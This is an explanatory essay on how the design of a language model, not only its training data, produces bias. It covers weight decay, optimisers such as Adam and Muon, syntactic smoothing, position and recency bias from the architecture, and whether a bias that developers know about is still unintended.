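### Is bias a data problem?

Many researchers blame the training text, with good evidence. Replacing masculine pronouns with feminine ones in the text used late in Pythia's training reduced the model's gender bias without any change to its design. In *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias Is a Data Problem"*, Hooker (2021) objects to the further belief that a model merely reflects its data and adds no harm of its own.

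She argues that repairing data is harder than it sounds. *Bias in the Machine?*, a later paper on AI ethics, summarises two conditions she sets for this. Developers must know in advance which sensitive attributes lead to harm and have complete, reliable labels for them. For a corpus of three trillion tokens, that would mean labelling the dialect of every text and the nationality of everyone it mentions. Even then, a model could pick up the same information from correlated details, such as place names.

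Hooker also writes that the choice of training length can reduce accuracy for groups with little data, as can differential privacy, which adds random noise during training to protect individual records. Both effects make sense in terms of frequency, because models learn rare patterns late and noise more easily obscures patterns that appear in only a few examples.

The training objective, weight decay and the optimiser can all change how much a skew in the training text affects the model, but only if the text is skewed to begin with. If every word were equally common, for example, weighting words by frequency would make no difference. Similarly, a low sampling temperature sharpens a skew that the model has already learned. However, preferences for particular positions in a text can arise without any skew in the data.

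### What the average loss leaves out

The standard loss is an average over positions, so each token counts in proportion to its share of the text. Suppose a text contains only two tokens, "the" 990 times and "doekoe" 10 times, and the model's loss is 0.1 on the first and 3.0 on the second. The standard average is

$$0.99 \times 0.1 + 0.01 \times 3.0 = 0.129$$

A token-balanced loss, which gives every kind of token the same weight, is

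$$\frac{0.1 + 3.0}{2} = 1.55$$

Halving the loss on "the" would lower the standard average loss by about 0.05, while halving it on "doekoe" would lower the average by only 0.015, even though the model's predictions of "doekoe" would improve far more.

The average loss is still lowest when the model's probabilities match the text, so this weighting doesn't have to distort the result. Frequency matters when improving predictions of one token makes predictions of another worse, or when training stops before the model has learned the rarer token.

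Training on the balanced loss would create a different problem: the model would overestimate the probability of rare words. If a word is the correct continuation in 1% of cases and errors on that word count 99 times as much as other errors, the loss is lowest when the model gives the word a probability of 50%. The balanced loss is therefore more useful for finding neglected words than for training.

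### Weight decay

Weight decay shrinks all of a model's weights slightly at every training step. Developers use it to keep training stable and reach a lower loss. But the output layer can predict a token confidently only if its weights for that token are large. Decay shrinks those weights at every step, and they grow back mainly when the token appears in the training data, so the weights for rare tokens have fewer chances to recover.

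Pinto, Galanti and Balestriero (2024), in *The Fair Language Model Paradox*, measured the effect in four models with 270 million to 3 billion parameters. They trained the models on film reviews with a vocabulary of 32,005 tokens, using several levels of weight decay and five random seeds for each. These are their losses at the end of training:

| Weight decay | Average loss | Token-balanced loss |
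|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.051 | 0.066 |
| 0.1 | 0.052 | 0.070 |
| 0.3 | 0.054 | 0.078 |
| 0.5 | 0.056 | 0.090 |
| 1.0 | 0.068 | 0.163 |

With weight decay set to 0.5, the average loss was 10% higher than without decay, while the balanced loss was 36% higher. At 1.0, the balanced loss was about two and a half times its original value. Pinto and colleagues also found that weight decay considerably raised the loss on tokens that occurred one to three times but hardly changed it for tokens that occurred tens of thousands of times.

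The higher weight decay settings are less extreme than they look, because each step shrinks the weights by the weight decay multiplied by the learning rate, which was only 0.00005 here. At a learning rate of 0.0003, which is common for large models, a weight decay of 0.17 would shrink the weights as much per step as 1.0 did in this experiment.

A bigger limitation is that the models had nearly memorised the reviews. With batches of 64, 10,000 training steps make about 26 passes through the smaller dataset of 25,000 reviews, and accuracy per token was still 98.7% at the highest decay setting in the table. The results were also measured only on the training text. They show that decay makes a model less confident about rare tokens it has seen many times, but a large model that reads most of its text once could behave differently.

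Pinto and colleagues also explain the result with a simplified model from earlier work, in which the vectors that reach the output layer are free parameters. If the same decay λ applies to these vectors and to the output weights, the best solution ignores any token whose number of occurrences n satisfies

$$n \le \lambda^2 N^2\,\frac{V-1}{V}$$

for N training examples and a vocabulary of V tokens. With 10,000 examples and a λ of 0.00032, the cut-off is 10 occurrences. Doubling λ raises it to 40. In this model, the neglect of rare tokens is part of the optimal solution, so longer training would not fix it.

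Pinto and colleagues warn that weight decay favours the language of majority groups. That is plausible for names and dialect words that rarely appear in text, but they tested neither.

### How the optimiser treats rare words

The optimiser is the rule that turns errors into changes to the weights. The simplest one, gradient descent, moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) compared gradient descent with Adam, another optimiser, by training a small GPT-2 on Wikipedia articles. Gradient descent made little or no progress on the rarest words, while Adam made progress on words of every frequency.

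They illustrate the reason with a toy problem in which each class k has its own weight w, the ideal value is zero, and the class makes up a share π of the data. With a step size of α, the weight after t steps of gradient descent is

$$w_k^{(t)} = (1-\alpha\pi_k)^t\,w_k^{(0)}$$

If one class makes up 10% of the data and another 0.01%, gradient descent with a step size of 10 brings the common class to its ideal value in one step, but the rare class still has about 90% of its original error after 100 steps. A much larger step size would make the common class unstable. Adam divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size, which largely cancels the effect of class frequency, so both classes move at a similar speed.

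Kunstner and colleagues altered a standard set of handwritten digits to test whether skewed frequencies were responsible. Half of the new dataset consisted of the ten original digits, with about 5,000 images each. The other half consisted of about 10,000 new classes, with five images each. Gradient descent and Adam both reduced the loss to zero on the original digits, but gradient descent made almost no progress on the rare classes, while Adam learned from them too.

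Skewed frequencies alone are not enough to cause bias, though. Gradient descent learns rare classes quickly if the examples have almost nothing in common, because learning one example then does not interfere with learning another.

Developers who use the Adam optimizer already avoid most, but not all, of the disadvantage for rare associations, although they adopted it because it trains models faster.

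#### Rare facts under Adam and Muon

*Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares Adam with Muon, a newer optimiser for weight matrices. Muon splits each update into simple components, as rank reduction does with a finished matrix, but it gives all the components the same strength instead of deleting the weak ones. If common facts dominate the strong components, equalising the components stops those facts from dominating the update.

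The training data consisted of questions about invented people, such as where they were born or which company they worked for. The most common person had 196,608 training examples and the rarest had six each. These are the percentages of answers whose first token was correct after 10,000 steps, for a model with 160 million parameters:

| Optimiser | 96 examples | 24 examples | 6 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
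| Gradient descent with momentum | 42.2 | 29.4 | 12.6 |
| Adam | 100 | 89.0 | 26.4 |
| Muon | 100 | 100 | 97.6 |
| Muon for query and key matrices only | 100 | 94.0 | 28.6 |
| Muon for all but query and key matrices | 100 | 99.8 | 95.4 |

In the last two rows, changing the optimiser for the query and key matrices, which set the attention weights, barely helped the rarest people. Nearly all of the improvement came from changing it for the value and output matrices of the attention layers and for the feed-forward layers. In this task, the disadvantage for rare associations therefore came mainly from how the model learned to store them, and little came from how it learned to distribute attention.

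The model trained with Adam learned rare facts slowly. For people with 24 examples, its accuracy rose from 29.8% after 5,000 steps to 89.0% after 10,000. Longer training might have closed more of the gap, but a real model's training data may include a rare fact only a few times. The people in this experiment were also interchangeable, so the results are not evidence about stereotypes.

Wang and colleagues also prove, for a one-layer model, that Muon learns common and rare facts almost equally well. Adam can do the same when the embeddings of different facts use separate coordinates, but it can learn the facts unevenly when the embeddings overlap.

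#### Probabilities that settle too low

Adam may also leave the probabilities of rare tokens too low. Kar (2026), in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, traces this to the same division that helps the model learn rare words quickly. At most steps a rare token is absent, and a small gradient pushes its score down. When the token appears, a large gradient pushes its score up, but the running estimate of the gradient's size jumps too, so the optimiser divides the upward push by a large number. The estimate then shrinks until the token appears again, so the downward pushes become larger.

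For RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum, Kar derives the point at which the pushes balance. If a token has a true frequency of q and appears at regular intervals, its predicted probability p settles at approximately

$$\frac{p}{q} = \frac{\kappa}{2\,(e^{\kappa/2}-1)} \qquad\qquad \kappa = \frac{1-\beta_2}{qB}$$

where B is the number of tokens in a batch and β₂ controls how slowly the running estimate changes. With a β₂ of 0.95 and batches of 4,096 tokens, a token that makes up 0.0012% of the text has a κ of about 1 and gets 77% of its true probability. A token ten times rarer gets about 3%. Lowering the learning rate does not help, because it shrinks the upward and downward pushes equally.

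In simulations where tokens appeared at random intervals, the bias was larger than the formula predicts. At a κ of about 5, the typical probability was around 3% of the true value instead of the predicted 22%. Plain gradient descent showed almost no such bias.

However, large language models usually train on much larger batches, which reduces the effect. With four million tokens per batch, κ reaches 1 only for tokens rarer than one in 80 million. The formula also covers only the part of a token's score that is the same in every context, so it does not predict what happens to a rare link between two words.

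Kar's result is consistent with that of Kunstner and colleagues, because a model can learn rare words much faster with Adam than with gradient descent and still assign them probabilities that are somewhat too low.

### Spreading the training signal

Syntactic smoothing is meant to reduce frequency bias by changing what the model learns from each word. Diehl Martinez, Goriely and colleagues (2024) measured this bias in *Mitigating Frequency Bias and Anisotropy in Language Model Pre-Training with Syntactic Smoothing* using pairs of sentences, such as the grammatical "Grace's piano teachers are known" and the ungrammatical "Grace's piano teachers are replied". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. The bias is the model's accuracy on pairs where the grammatical sentence has the more common words minus its accuracy on pairs where the ungrammatical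 sentence does. It was as high as 13.7 percentage points in standard models.

Normally, the correct word is the whole target at each position. Syntactic smoothing reserves a fraction α of the target for other words:

$$t_i = \begin{cases} 1-\alpha & \text{if } i \text{ is the correct word} \\[4pt] \alpha\,\dfrac{s(i,j)}{\sum_k s(k,j)} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here j is the correct word, the sum runs over the vocabulary, and s measures how similarly two words are distributed over parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs. A rare verb therefore learns a little whenever a common verb appears. The comparison included ordinary label smoothing, which spreads the fraction evenly over all words. MNLI tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another:

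| Training target | Frequency bias | Grammar accuracy | MNLI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct word only | 9.8 | 71.4 | 69.6 |
| Half spread evenly | 2.7 | 73.0 | 69.0 |
| A fifth spread by part of speech | 2.9 | 73.2 | 69.7 |
| Half spread by part of speech | −0.2 | 72.1 | 67.2 |

The strongest smoothing removed almost all of the bias but lowered the MNLI score by 2.4 points. Milder smoothing, or spreading the signal evenly, achieved most of that reduction with almost no loss on these tests. When Diehl Martinez and colleagues started with half of the target spread by part of speech and gradually reduced that share to zero, the final bias was 5.7. Part of the bias came back under the ordinary objective, which is good evidence that this objective helps to cause it.

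There is another drawback for models that write text. If half of every target probability goes to other words, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities differ, by design, from those in the text. A chatbot that sampled from them would often choose the wrong word. The experiment did not test this, because it used a small masked model trained on about ten million tokens of English.

Diehl Martinez and colleagues note that the names of women and non-white people tend to be among the rarer words in many datasets. They suspect that smoothing might help with social bias, but they did not measure it. Smoothing by part of speech makes a rare name more like an average noun, which could improve the model's grammar around the name without adding any information about the person.

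### Position in the text

Position bias is the clearest case of a preference that comes from the architecture. In a model that reads from left to right, the first token is visible from every position and the last token only from its own. With several attention layers, this difference adds up. Suppose there are three tokens, and every position divides its attention equally among the tokens it can see. The second position then passes on a half share of the first token, and the third position receives the first token both directly and through the second. These are the shares of each token in what reaches the third position:

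| Attention layers | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.04 |

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the first token's share approaches 1 as the number of layers grows, whatever the tokens mean. The proof covers attention-only networks without residual connections, so the bias may be less extreme in a real model.

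Wu and colleagues also trained small networks on sequences of eight labeled items followed by a query. The network had to give the label of the item that matched the query. The training data had no position bias, because the matching item was equally likely to be in any place. For the test, the researchers put two identical items in different places and compared accuracy when the correct label belonged to the earlier one with accuracy when it belonged to the later one.

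A two-layer network without residual connections or any encoding of position was 7.7 points more accurate for the first position than for the last, and the gap was 10.6 points with six layers. The gap in the six-layer network was 43.6 points with residual connections and rotary encoding, the usual way of representing position in current models. Nothing in the training data favored the first position, so the bias must have come from the design.

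#### A pull towards recent words

Other parts of the architecture favour recent tokens. Kim, Liu and colleagues found that layer normalisation, which rescales each vector to a standard size, can cause this bias without any learned weights (*LayerNorm Induces Recency Bias in Transformer Decoders*, 2026).

A simplified case shows how. Suppose the tokens start as unrelated vectors of equal length, and the first attention layer averages all the tokens each position can see. The fourth position then holds an average of four tokens, the third an average of three, and the first only its own token. The later positions have more in common with each other, and after normalisation the similarity between positions i and j, with j the earlier one, is

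$$\cos(x_i, x_j) = \sqrt{\frac{j}{i}}$$

The fourth position has a similarity of 0.87 with the third and 0.5 with the first, so the next attention layer would give the third a higher score. Without normalisation, averaging more tokens also produces a shorter vector, which exactly cancels the third position's advantage.

In simulations with more realistic attention, Kim and colleagues found a modest preference for nearer tokens. They measured how often the nearer of two earlier tokens got the higher score, with 50% meaning no preference. With residual connections and embeddings that share a direction, as those of trained models do, the nearer token scored higher 59.3% of the time for vectors of 16 numbers and 54.6% for vectors of 64. When the embeddings shared no direction, the preference almost disappeared. The analysis leaves out feed-forward layers and rotary encoding.

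A preference for recent tokens within each layer can coexist with a growing influence of early tokens across layers. Wu and colleagues show this for an encoding that reduces attention scores by a fixed amount m for each step of distance. After t layers, the most influential token is approximately

$$x^{*} = \frac{t}{e^{m}-1}$$

positions back. With an m of 0.1, that is about 114 positions after 12 layers and 456 after 48. A deeper model therefore draws on earlier text even though every layer favours what came last.

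#### What the data adds

Training data can also create position biases. Language models often use information at the beginning and end of a long text better than information in the middle. Wu and colleagues reproduced this pattern by training networks on sequences in which the matching item was always first or last. When they left out position encoding, the network learned to prefer only the first position, although the data favored both positions equally. The mask had made the preference for the first position much easier to learn.

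Position bias can become social bias if a person's place in a list depends on who they are. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, the order of two names affected a model's choice more than race or gender did. Such an effect makes hiring decisions arbitrary but favours no group on average if the employer shuffles the applicants, whereas if the software lists them alphabetically, people called Adams always come before people called Zhang. The models in that study had also learned from text in which order carries meaning, so it is unclear how much of their preference came from the attention mask.

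### Is a known side effect still unintended?

Developers use weight decay to keep training stable, but since 2024 they have also been able to read that it may harm the prediction of rare words. It is debatable whether that harm is still unintended if a developer leaves the setting unchanged.

Bias caused by a design choice such as weight decay is unintended if "intended" means that the developer was trying to bring it about. One test is to ask what would happen if the effect disappeared. If a programmer wrote a rule to rank applicants by nationality and the ranking disappeared, the rule would have failed. A developer who uses weight decay would lose nothing if it stopped putting rare words at a disadvantage, and would probably be pleased. Philosophers draw a similar line between effects a person intends and effects a person merely foresees. The claim that no designer programmed a ranking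 relies only on this sense of "intended".

The opposite answer is that keeping an avoidable bias is a decision, even if nobody intended the bias at first. Hooker's argument points toward this answer, because if some designs are less harmful than others, a developer who knowingly keeps a more harmful one cannot put all the blame on the data.

How much to blame a developer for an unintended bias depends on the alternatives. The strongest form of syntactic smoothing made a model worse at another task, so a developer could have a good reason not to use it. A developer has a weaker excuse for choosing Adam over Muon, because in the experiments by Wang and colleagues, Muon also lowered the loss on ordinary web text, from 3.92 to 3.57. The causal mask is hard to replace because it lets a model learn from every position without access to the token it has to predict, but anyone who uses a model to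 compare applicants can shuffle their order.

Whether a bias is unintended also depends on what the developer measures. A developer who looks only at the average loss may not know that a model predicts rare words poorly. But training already computes the loss at every position, and grouping those losses by token takes little extra work.
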